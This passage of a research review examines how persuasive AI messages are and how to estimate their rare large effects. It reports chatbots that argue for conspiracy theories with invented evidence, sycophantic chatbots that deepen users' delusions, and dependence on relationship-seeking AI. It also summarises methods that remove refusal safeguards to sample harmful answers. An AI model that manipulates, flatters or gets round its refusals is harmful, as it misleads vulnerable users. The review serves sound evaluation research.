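One experiment tested a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. Among 860 people recruited online, the article raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats. Coppock presents this as clear evidence of parallel persuasion because both parties moved towards the article's position. But Republicans, who already favoured the tax more, moved about twice as far, so the article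 widened the gap between the parties.

In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist John Sides asks whether persuasion is still parallel when one party moves two or three times as much as the other. Sides reports Coppock's answer that equal changes in underlying opinion can look unequal on a survey scale, for example because someone who already chooses the highest option cannot go any higher. Andrew Little, another of the five critics, suggests that biased reasoning would weaken the effect of unwelcome arguments more often than reverse it. If so, the absence of backfire doesn't show that people reason without bias.

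The critics also question how many real messages the hypothesis covers. Coppock excludes information about which party supports a policy, because it can push Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions. Sides and Eunji Kim reply that much of politics consists of such party cues. Jamie Druckman points out that the book leaves out targeted messages and does not examine whether people differ in their ability or motivation to think about an argument.

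The book's finding that backfire is rare is probably its most useful result for evaluations of AI, and the critics agree with it. If backfire were common, a small average effect could hide large effects in opposite directions. But the evidence concerns group averages, and some individuals may still move the wrong way while their group moves the right way. The evidence therefore does not fully justify the assumption behind the tighter bound on large effects, which is that nobody moves the wrong way.

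### Equal averages with different tails

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, report a case in which two averages are nearly equal but the number of large changes differs. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate its truth from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated the theory again. In most of the studies, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

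In the first study, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. On average, the chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. But 16 percent of participants moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the chatbot persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, but led a smaller number to abandon one almost completely.

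The study had no control group, because earlier experiments had found essentially no average change in belief among people who talked to an AI about something else. Individual ratings may still have gone up and down, so the 16 and 7 percent figures are not reliable counts of people whom the chatbot moved by 40 points. Random error should be about the same in both groups, but the confidence intervals imply that the changes had a standard deviation of about 24 points when the chatbot argued against the theory and about 17 when it argued for it.

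Some of the difference may come from the rating scale. Everyone started between 25 and 75, with an average of 55. A person who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. More people therefore had room for a large fall than for a large rise, so the advantage of arguing against a theory may be smaller than it appears from the percentages.

An average can also hide differences in what the model did. When the researchers told standard GPT-4o to argue for a theory using only accurate information, belief rose by an average of just 4.55 points. In 14.8 percent of these conversations, the chatbot did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points among those participants, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points among the rest. When the model was told to argue against a theory under the same restriction, it still lowered belief by 11 points.

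Two chatbots that change private beliefs equally may also differ in how much they change what people say in public. In the last study, which used four newer models, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while arguing for it increased that share by less than 9 points with every model. One of the four, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories.

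To find out who was easiest to move, Costello and colleagues pooled the studies and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that finds which of many characteristics predict larger effects. They estimated the difference in belief between being told that a theory is true and being told that it is false. This difference was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most movable quarter. Both figures are predicted from participants' characteristics, because the effect on each individual was not measured.

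Political identification, conservatism, religiosity, race and age were not reliably associated with how far people moved, which fits Coppock's argument. But people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, and frequent users of AI were harder to move. The advertising experiments did not compare people by their attitudes to AI, so the critics were right that groups can look alike because nobody has divided people by the trait that matters.

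### Severe effects on a few users

Some people have developed delusions or become dependent on a chatbot during long periods of use. Such cases would barely change an average effect. If a chatbot raised one user in 2,000 from 0% to 100% belief in a false claim, average belief would rise by 0.05 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary persuasion experiment to detect.

The most serious claims are in lawsuits. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that two legal organizations filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. These are one side's claims, and they cannot show how common such harm is.

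Measured rates come from companies and a hospital. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress in a given week. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used a language model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at one US medical center for mentions of AI.

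| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that such a distortion had occurred | 0.048% |
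| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose records describe chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 0.013% |

The rates are not comparable because they are based on different units: users, conversations and patients. Even a tiny rate can mean many people. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* converts OpenAI's 0.07 percent into 560,000 users a week.

Rates this low are also sensitive to classification errors. OpenAI warns that for a condition affecting one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000 would produce a rate of 0.1 percent even if nobody was ill. But Sharma and colleagues consider their 0.048 percent a lower bound, since people who act on a false belief may never return to tell the chatbot. The hospital study could find only cases in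 which a clinician had written about AI.

None of these rates measures the effect of chatbots, because none shows how many of the same people would have become ill without one. Of the 28 patients Bergson and colleagues found, 18 had existing symptoms that the chatbot appeared to make worse, and only three were previously healthy people in whom it appeared to bring on new ones. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, which suggests that people may be vulnerable early in the illness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence cannot yet establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

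Chat logs show what happens in severe cases, but not how common such cases are. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The researchers had no logs from unharmed users, so they could not tell whether that figure is unusual. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 test conversations from the logs of 18 such users who reported harm and found that current chatbots still behave in ways linked to delusions.

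A few randomized experiments have studied dependence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 23.0 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who talked to an AI that sought a relationship rather than one that avoided it. They estimate one for every 11 when the AI also had emotional conversations instead of political ones.

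*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) provides contrary evidence. Four weeks after the study ended, 22 percent of those assigned to a companion chatbot said they had continued using it, compared with 62 percent of those assigned to word games. But the study was too small to reliably detect rare harm. If a chatbot made one user in 1,000 seriously dependent, a study with 78 people in the chatbot group would have about a 7 percent chance of including a case.

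Other research suggests who may be at risk. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or felt more socially attracted to it, became more dependent on it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that clinicians see a minority of users drift towards delusions over days or weeks, which a ten-minute test would miss.

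### Whether this is persuasion

Most of the cases above don't fit Noels and colleagues' definition of persuasion, because nobody chose beforehand which way users' beliefs should move. Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots most often risked distorting reality by validating what users already believed, so the direction came from the user. Users often came back for more confirmation.

The mechanism can still resemble persuasion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that tends to agree. The user can become confident in a false belief even if the chatbot states only facts, because it selects the facts that support what the user already suspects. Costello and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o, when told to argue for conspiracy theories truthfully, could still mislead people by choosing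 which facts to mention.

A conventional persuasion evaluation could miss this kind of influence even if it were common. Suppose half of a chatbot's users lean towards a claim and half lean against it, and the chatbot agrees with all of them, so each moves 10 points further in the direction they already leaned. The average effect on belief in the claim would be zero. To detect the change, researchers would have to measure how far users move from their own starting points and compare this with users randomly assigned to a less agreeable version of the chatbot.

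## What is gained by matching messages to people

A sender promoting one position can still use different arguments for different people. Campaigners call this microtargeting when they use personal data to choose each person's argument. It became notorious after the 2016 US election because of how the firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data. Language models have made it cheaper, since they can write a new message for every recipient. An evaluation that reports only the average effect of untargeted messages leaves out any persuasion that targeting adds.

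### When the best message depends on the audience

Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, and a campaign has two messages with these true effects in percentage points:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 12 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Message B | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |

Matching messages to groups gains nothing here, even though group 1 moves five times as far as group 2 on average, because message A is better for both groups. A campaign that knows who belongs to which group sends the same message as one that does not. Knowing the groups could still help it decide whom to contact if contact is expensive.

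If we swap the two effects in group 2, so that A moves it by 1 pp and B by 3 pp, A is still the best single message, with an average effect of 6.5 pp. Sending A to group 1 and B to group 2 gives 7.5 pp, a gain of 1 pp, or 15 percent. The gain is the share of people for whom B works better (one half) times B's advantage over A among them (2 pp).

Statisticians call it an interaction when the difference between two messages' effects varies from group to group. Sending different messages to different groups is worthwhile only if the ranking of the messages also reverses. In the table, A beats B by 4 pp in group 1 and by 2 pp in group 2, which is an interaction, but A is the better message for both groups.

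With many messages, the gain depends on how much they differ in general quality and how much in their fit with particular groups. Let q be the standard deviation of quality and f the standard deviation of fit. If both follow bell curves, and a message's fit with one group is unrelated to its fit with the other, a sender who knows all the true effects and chooses among N messages can expect

gain from matching = c(N) × [√(q² + f²) − √(q² + f²/2)].

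The first square root is the spread of effects within one group. The second is the spread of the messages' average effects across both groups, which is smaller because good and bad fits partly cancel. The formula does not depend on how easily each group is persuaded overall. With ten messages, c(N) is 1.54, so if q and f are both 2 pp, matching adds 0.6 pp to the effect of the best single message. If q is 3 pp and f is 1 pp, it adds only 0.1 pp.

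### Choosing among tested ads

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues measured the gain from matching messages to people in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). According to an MIT News article about the research, they ran survey experiments in 2022 on two policies, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads or, in the control group, received only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a machine-learning model that picks an ad for each person.

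The second phase, with more than 5,000 people, compared three strategies: showing everyone the ad that had done best in the first phase, showing each person a random ad, and showing each person the ad that the model picked based on one to four of their personal characteristics.

Targeting ads by a single characteristic, such as party, was about 70 percent more persuasive than showing everyone the best ad. Using more characteristics did not make the ads more persuasive. The advantage varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment about a less common campaign situation.

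The comparison with the best single ad makes this result informative. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) similarly trained a model to choose among five ads against Joe Biden, with a control group that saw the ads at random. Beating random ads does not by itself show that matching helps, because a model that learned only which ad was best overall would also beat them. In the two-message example after the swap, random messages average 6 pp. Targeting beats them by 1.5 pp, but a third of that gain comes from simply preferring message A.

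A gain of 70 percent is surprisingly large. Under the formula's assumptions, matching messages to two equal groups can raise the effect by at most 41 percent, and only if the average message has no effect. The gain may have exceeded this limit because the ads appealed to one group while putting off the other, or because the characteristic divided people into more than two groups. The absolute gain could still be modest. If the best single ad moved people by 2 percentage points, a 70 percent gain would add another 1.4 percentage points.

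Further characteristics did not help, perhaps because the ranking of the ads depends on only one characteristic, or perhaps because the data are too thin to show the effects of the others. To see how thin data can mislead, suppose a campaign tests each of ten messages on 800 people, answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and q and f are both 2 pp. Only party affects which message fits, but the campaign doesn't know that.

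| What the campaign chooses | People per message in each group | Apparent gain over an average message | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message for everyone | 800 | 4.0 pp | 3.5 pp |
| One for each of two parties | 400 | 4.8 pp | 4.0 pp |
| One for each of 16 groups | 50 | 7.0 pp | 2.7 pp |

The campaign does worst with 16 groups, even though it appears to do best, because it picks each group's winning message from very noisy results. A model that pools information across similar groups can avoid much of this loss, but it cannot create reversals where none exist.

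For a campaign with this kind of test data, an evaluation's untargeted average is too low because it omits both the gain from finding the best message and the further gain from matching messages to people. The 70 percent figure cannot simply be applied to a language model's average to correct this, because it comes from particular ads about two policies.

### Asking a language model to write for one person

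Most users of a language model have no such data, so they can only describe the recipient and ask for a suitable message. Researchers were slow to test this approach. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly personalized the messages.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran a test with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four issues while the participants took the survey. For the targeted messages, the prompt included one to nine of the reader's characteristics, such as age, religion and party, and an instruction to use them without letting the reader notice. For the untargeted messages, the prompt was only to write an argument that would persuade "a person". Another group read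 messages written for someone with different characteristics from their own. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with a control group.

| Issue | Targeted | Untargeted | Wrongly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
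| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The untargeted messages did significantly better on China and NATO. Overall, they did better by 1.37 percentage points, but this difference was not significant (P = 0.226). That P value implies that the 95 percent confidence interval for the advantage of targeting is roughly −3.6 to 0.8 percentage points, so a large average gain is unlikely. Each additional characteristic in the prompt added 0.13 percentage points, which is not significantly different from zero.

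On NATO, correctly targeted messages beat wrongly targeted ones by 4.7 percentage points, so GPT-4 had evidently written messages that suited some readers better than others. Yet a generic message would have persuaded those readers even more. Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The most persuasive arguments may appeal to people regardless of their characteristics, GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or its training may have led it to treat each group as a stereotype.

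Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain, in two experiments in May 2024 with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans. The topics were immigration and whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom. All the treatments moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 pp, and the experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 pp between them. But when the researchers had a model summarize each text in a sentence, the core arguments were largely the same in every condition. The researchers did this deliberately, to isolate the effect of customization, so they tested whether tailoring the presentation of an argument helps, not whether different people need different arguments.

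The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, where personalization added 0.43 percentage points on average (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64). Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. They gave the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation, trained it on personalized conversations, and used a selector trained with personal data. None of these added more than 1 percentage point in any study, and instructing the model to present facts and evidence had a much larger effect.

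The experiments of Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed a gain of 0.43 pp, so these results are compatible. That figure covers only what the model gained from additional information about the person. It does not include the value of adapting during the conversation, which a chatbot can do without any personal data by responding to what the participant writes.

These experiments suggest that an untargeted average is a nearly accurate estimate of how persuasive a model is when the user does no more than add a profile to the prompt. The average may be slightly too high for a 200-word message by GPT-4, and it is probably too low by less than a point for conversations with the models of early 2025.

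### Why some studies report larger gains

The best-known evidence that personalization makes a language model more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents of both kinds received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher after debating GPT-4 with this information than after debating a human without it. When GPT-4 also lacked the information, the odds were 21.9 percent higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

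Both numbers compare GPT-4 with humans, so they do not show that personalization made it more persuasive. The original article reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without personalization (P = 0.04), but this was a calculation error. *Author Correction* (2026) gives the corrected result as a 48.7 percent increase in the odds, with a 95 percent interval from −2.9 to 127.6 percent (P = 0.07). That interval is compatible with no gain, a gain as small as the one in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, or a very large one, so an evaluator can't use the result to adjust an untargeted average in either direction.

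A profile may also be unusually useful in a debate. Salvi and colleagues told participants which side to argue, so what they wrote did not necessarily reveal what they believed. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot can learn much of what a person believes from their replies, so a profile adds less. This explanation is speculative, and with only 150 debates for each type of opponent, chance could explain the whole difference from other studies.

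Other positive results concern personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies, with 1,788 participants, in which messages ChatGPT matched to psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones. Teeny and Matz have argued that demographic facts are the wrong thing to target, because many people attach little importance to them. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their own experiment, which used one model and one prompt, does not rule out gains from other approaches.

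Some studies of personality measure outcomes that are easier to change than opinions. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, for example, asked people to rate how persuasive they found political ads on a five-point scale. The researchers estimate that replacing a typical mismatch between ad and personality with a perfect match would move another 2,490 people in 100,000 past the midpoint. Going from the worst match to the best would move 11,405, but no campaign would deliberately choose the worst match. People can also rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's style affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much people gave to charity.

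In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money in actual donations than generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first. The researchers attribute the difference to a closer match between the messages' writers and recipients in the second study. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies. A sender with unreliable data may therefore do better without personalization. If that sender personalizes anyway, the average effect of untargeted messages would overstate the sender's influence.

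Openly mentioning someone's background can backfire even when the information is correct. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people judged an invented plan for flood defences. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued against the experts' advice, using the same arguments for everyone. In some conditions, it announced that it would explain these arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies. On its own, this made the assistant less persuasive. Adding praise and emojis made it as persuasive as the plain assistant again, but no more so.

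Experiments without an untailored version can overstate the effect of personalization. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every chatbot tailored its answers to people's political preferences. A later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy, but a fourth experiment that included a group without it found no significant difference. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) used AI conversations to reduce belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans, and tailoring to values worked about as well as tailoring to information. Both versions addressed the participant's own claim, and neither comparison group received an equally detailed generic argument, so the gain from tailoring is unknown.

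### Writing for a person and choosing for a group

Much of the apparent conflict between Tappin and colleagues and the experiments with GPT-4 arises because the two tasks were different. Tappin and colleagues knew from thousands of responses which ads had worked on people like the recipient, while GPT-4 had to guess from a description. Earlier results showed that language models are mediocre at predicting which of two arguments will persuade, and predicting which one will do better among Republicans than among Democrats is probably harder. Hackenburg and Margetts's result may therefore reflect poor guesses, and it does not show that every group ranks messages in the same order.

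However, the personalized selector in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* gained little even though it had learned from real conversations and the participants' characteristics, which is a reason not to be too optimistic about data. The replies it chose from may have been too similar for their ranking to differ much between people, whereas Tappin and colleagues chose from separately made ads.

A campaign can also combine the two approaches by asking a model for many arguments, testing them on a sample and sending each party the one that persuaded its members most. In the invented test above, choosing one message for everyone adds 3.5 pp to the untargeted average, and choosing one for each party adds only another 0.5 pp. Matching would matter more if the parties differed more in how they responded to the arguments. An evaluator can find this out only by estimating each argument's effect in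 each party and retesting the best ones on new people.

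## Estimating the upper tail from limited data

Testing messages one at a time soon requires more people than an evaluator can recruit. Suppose that answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points. If n people read a message, their mean answer has a standard error of 30/√n points, so a standard error of 1 point requires 900 readers. Ranking 1,000 messages with that precision requires 900,000 people, which costs $2.25 million at the $2.50 per respondent that campaign practitioners report.

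An evaluator may only want to know how persuasive a model's best messages are, and can learn a good deal about this without identifying them. A campaign does have to identify the best message, because it needs to send it.

### Many messages with few readers each

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) illustrates the idea with a large set of coins that may be biased. Suppose we toss each coin twice. If every coin is fair, about a quarter show two heads. If half the coins always land heads and the other half always land tails, half show two heads and none shows one of each. Two tosses reveal little about any single coin, but we can easily distinguish the two cases from the results for the whole set.

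The single-message experiment spread its readers across many messages in much the same way. About 19,500 of its 25,982 participants read one of the 720 model-written messages, an average of 27 per message. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for a message with 27 readers is 5.8 pp, as large as the average effect. Hackenburg and colleagues still estimated the spread of true effects (τ) at 3.42 pp, to within about 0.6 pp.

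If K messages have equal numbers of readers and their true effects follow a bell curve, the standard error of the estimated τ is approximately

(τ² + SE²) / (τ × √(2K)),

where SE is the standard error for one message. The table applies this to 20,000 readers and a true τ of 3.42 pp.

| Messages | Readers per message | Standard error for one message | 95% margin of error for τ |
|---|---|---|---|
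| 20 | 1,000 | 0.9 pp | ±1.1 pp |
| 260 | 77 | 3.4 pp | ±0.6 pp |
| 720 | 28 | 5.7 pp | ±0.7 pp |
| 2,000 | 10 | 9.5 pp | ±0.9 pp |

Testing 2,000 messages on ten readers each gives a better estimate of τ, the standard deviation of true effects across messages, than measuring 20 messages precisely. This holds even though ten readers reveal almost nothing about any one message. The best design gives each message just enough readers to make the standard error of its estimated effect equal to τ. An evaluator doesn't know τ in advance, but a rough guess is enough because the margin of error changes slowly near the optimum.

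Estimating the whole shape of the distribution is harder than estimating its standard deviation. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong et al., 2019) studies yes-or-no outcomes, like the coin tosses, without assuming a shape for the distribution. It finds that with very many coins and only a few tosses of each, the smallest achievable error is proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of tosses per coin. Beyond some point, adding coins without adding tosses per coin doesn't reduce the error. This error is averaged over the whole distribution, so it can be small even when the estimate of the tail is badly wrong. An estimate that is right for 99 percent of messages and 10 pp too low for the top 1 percent has an average error of only 0.1 pp.

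### Quantiles from a mean and a spread

If true effects follow a bell curve, the mean μ and the spread τ determine every quantile:

quantile = μ + z × τ,

where z is 1.645 for the 95 percent quantile and 2.326 for the 99 percent quantile. With μ = 5.77 and τ = 3.42, the 95 percent quantile is 11.4 pp and the 99 percent quantile is 13.7 pp.

If the errors in the estimates of μ and τ are independent, the published intervals imply a 95 percent interval of about 11.6 to 15.9 pp for the 99 percent quantile. Most of this uncertainty comes from the mean, which is estimated from only ten issues.

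The quantiles also depend on which messages the evaluator includes. The quantiles above are for messages on an average issue by a model of average size. Adding the spread across issues and across models of the same size raises the standard deviation to 4.25 pp and the 99 percent quantile to 15.7 pp. But a sender who can't choose the issue gains nothing from the spread across issues.

### What another shape would change

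Researchers usually assume a bell curve because it is convenient. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* recommends describing the whole distribution of varying effects, not just the mean, but it mostly keeps the bell curve for lack of strong evidence either way. The choice of distribution has little effect on the estimated mean but a large effect on the estimated tail. All four distributions in this table have a mean of 5.77 pp and a standard deviation of 3.42 pp.

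| Shape of true effects | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | Mean of top 5% | Expected best of 100 | Share above 20 pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 11.4 | 13.7 | 12.8 | 14.4 | 0.002% |
| One message in five has no effect, the rest follow a bell curve | 10.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 12.2 | almost 0 |
| Skewed upward (lognormal) | 12.2 | 17.8 | 15.8 | 20.2 | 0.6% |
| Long tails on both sides (t distribution, 3 degrees of freedom) | 10.4 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 18.1 | 0.3% |

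The 95 percent quantile varies by no more than about 2 percentage points across the four distribution shapes, while the 99 percent quantile ranges from 11.8 to 17.8 percentage points. The 99.9 percent quantile would range from 13 to 27 percentage points.

Prediction intervals have the same problem, since their standard formula assumes a bell curve, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out. *Heterogeneity estimation in meta-analysis of standardized mean differences* compared 45 ways of estimating τ² on two published meta-analyses. In the one whose effects looked less like a bell curve, the prediction interval ran from 0.42 to 0.77 with one method and from −1.36 to 2.99 with another. *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random-effects normality assumption* counted 24 alternatives to the bell curve but found that published meta-analyses did not use them.

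The 720 messages could probably reveal a strong skew, which would help show which shape is right. Skewness measures asymmetry and is zero for a bell curve. The lognormal distribution in the table has a skewness of 2.0, but with 27 readers per message, sampling noise would reduce the skewness of the estimates to about 0.26. The standard error for 720 messages is 0.09, so a careful analysis might well detect the skew.

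A few highly persuasive messages would be much harder to detect. Suppose that 1 percent of messages move people by 20 pp and the rest follow a bell curve, with the same overall mean and standard deviation as before. The estimates would have a skewness of about 0.08, which is less than its standard error. About seven of the 720 messages would be highly persuasive, and most of those would have had only about 12 readers. The experiment therefore puts only loose limits on how persuasive the top 1 percent could be, and a sender with a hundred drafts and a good way to pick the best would be using messages from that group.

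### Choosing a statistic for the tail

An upper quantile is how persuasive a message has to be to beat a given share of the others, say 95 percent. It is the easiest tail statistic to estimate, but it doesn't measure how much more persuasive the messages above it are. The long-tailed distribution in the table has a lower 95 percent quantile than the bell curve, though it has more than a hundred times as many messages above 20 pp. Someone comparing two models by this quantile alone could easily judge the wrong one to be safer.

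The mean of the top 5 percent does take those messages into account, but it relies on the part of the distribution that is hardest to estimate from the data. One extraordinary message can raise it as much as many good ones. It also doesn't match how senders choose messages, since nobody picks one at random from the top 5 percent.

The expected best of N messages is the measure closest to what a sender actually does, but it assumes a perfect selector, one that always picks the most persuasive message. It also rises with N, from 14.4 pp for 100 messages to 16.9 pp for 1,000 under the bell curve, so an evaluator could make any model look more dangerous by choosing a larger N. Readers can't interpret the result unless the report gives both N and the selector's accuracy.

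The chance of exceeding a threshold is useful when a particular size of effect matters, such as a shift large enough to change the result of a vote. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication* uses this statistic to compare two bodies of research on whether babies prefer baby talk. It reports the share of true effects above zero and above 0.2 standard deviations, because distributions with similar means can still differ.

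If a share s of messages exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of N messages does so is 1 − (1 − s)^N. For a high threshold, this chance depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution. All four shapes put between 6 and 11 percent of messages above 10 pp. But the share above 20 pp is one in 63,000 under the bell curve and one in 180 under the lognormal distribution, so the chance of finding such a message among a hundred drafts is 0.2 percent under the bell curve and 43 percent under the lognormal.

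### Forecasting extremes from the ten highest scores

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central result is that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three shapes. A forecaster may therefore be able to extrapolate the tail of a distribution without knowing its middle.

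Jones and colleagues applied this to dangerous requests, each of which has some probability of getting a harmful answer from a model. They tested between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among up to 90,000. They first converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities. For each of the ten highest scores, they then calculated the share of tested requests that scored at least as high. For the Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted the line to the ten points, extended it to the share of interest, such as one in 90,000, and converted the score there back into a probability.

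The extrapolated probability can be much higher than any measured in the test. Suppose that the most dangerous of 1,000 tested requests gets a harmful answer 0.1 percent of the time, a score of −1.93. If the highest score rises by half a point for every tenfold increase in the number of requests, it will be about −0.93 among 100,000 requests, which corresponds to a harmful answer 8 percent of the time.

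The tests covered instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 powers of ten (a factor of about 250) for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The method came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and raising the number of test requests from 100 to 1,000 cut its error by 0.7 powers of ten. In a separate test, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely a model was to choose answers such as seeking power under its most dangerous system prompt (standing instructions from a developer). The average error in probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

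These forecasts are useful for very small probabilities, but an error of a factor of 50 would make an estimate of an effect in percentage points useless. Jones and colleagues add that chance can affect the line because it is based on only ten scores, and that the tested requests may not reach far enough into the tail for the line to be straight.

### Making rare outputs common

Angell and colleagues study the other source of variation, the different answers a model gives to the same request. If a harmful answer has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing, 500 ordinary attempts will produce none 95 percent of the time. So they use importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal signal that makes it refuse, collect answers from this version, and count each harmful answer in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it.

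Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of these answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. Of 500 answers, about 250 are harmful, and each of those counts as 1/5,000. Their total is 0.05, and dividing it by 500 gives the correct probability of one in 10,000.

In tests on five models, these estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also showed that the chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about one in eight million for one request and 28 percent for a rewording with the same meaning.

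Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70 percent, with good results. They split the requests at random, so rewordings of one request probably ended up in both parts, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new requests. The method also requires a judge that can recognise a harmful answer and access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that companies usually keep secret.

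### When people have to score the outputs

In both studies, a program scores the outputs. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues could even calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, with no sampling noise. Persuasion has no such scoring program, and the noise in human answers makes the extrapolation unreliable.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 messages on 27 people each and wants to forecast the effect of the best message in 100,000. If true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.42 pp, that effect is about 20 pp. But sampling error raises the standard deviation of the estimates to 6.7 pp, and extending their tail gives a forecast of 34 pp or more. The ten highest estimates belong mainly to messages that happened to draw favorable readers, so a line extended from them reflects sampling error more than persuasiveness. With 900 readers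 per message, the forecast would be a reasonable 21 pp, but that again requires 900,000 people.

Importance sampling can estimate how persuasive a model's messages are on average, but it doesn't work for the upper tail. An evaluator could steer a model towards persuasive writing, show the messages to people and reweight the results to represent what the original model would write. Errors in the measured effects would cancel out in the weighted average, but not in the share of messages above a threshold. With 27 readers per message, 8.5 percent of messages would appear to move people by more than 15 percentage points, when the true share is 0.3 percent. Reweighting can't correct this, because the weights account for how the messages were chosen and not for who happened to read them. To steer the model, the evaluator would also have to know what makes writing persuasive.

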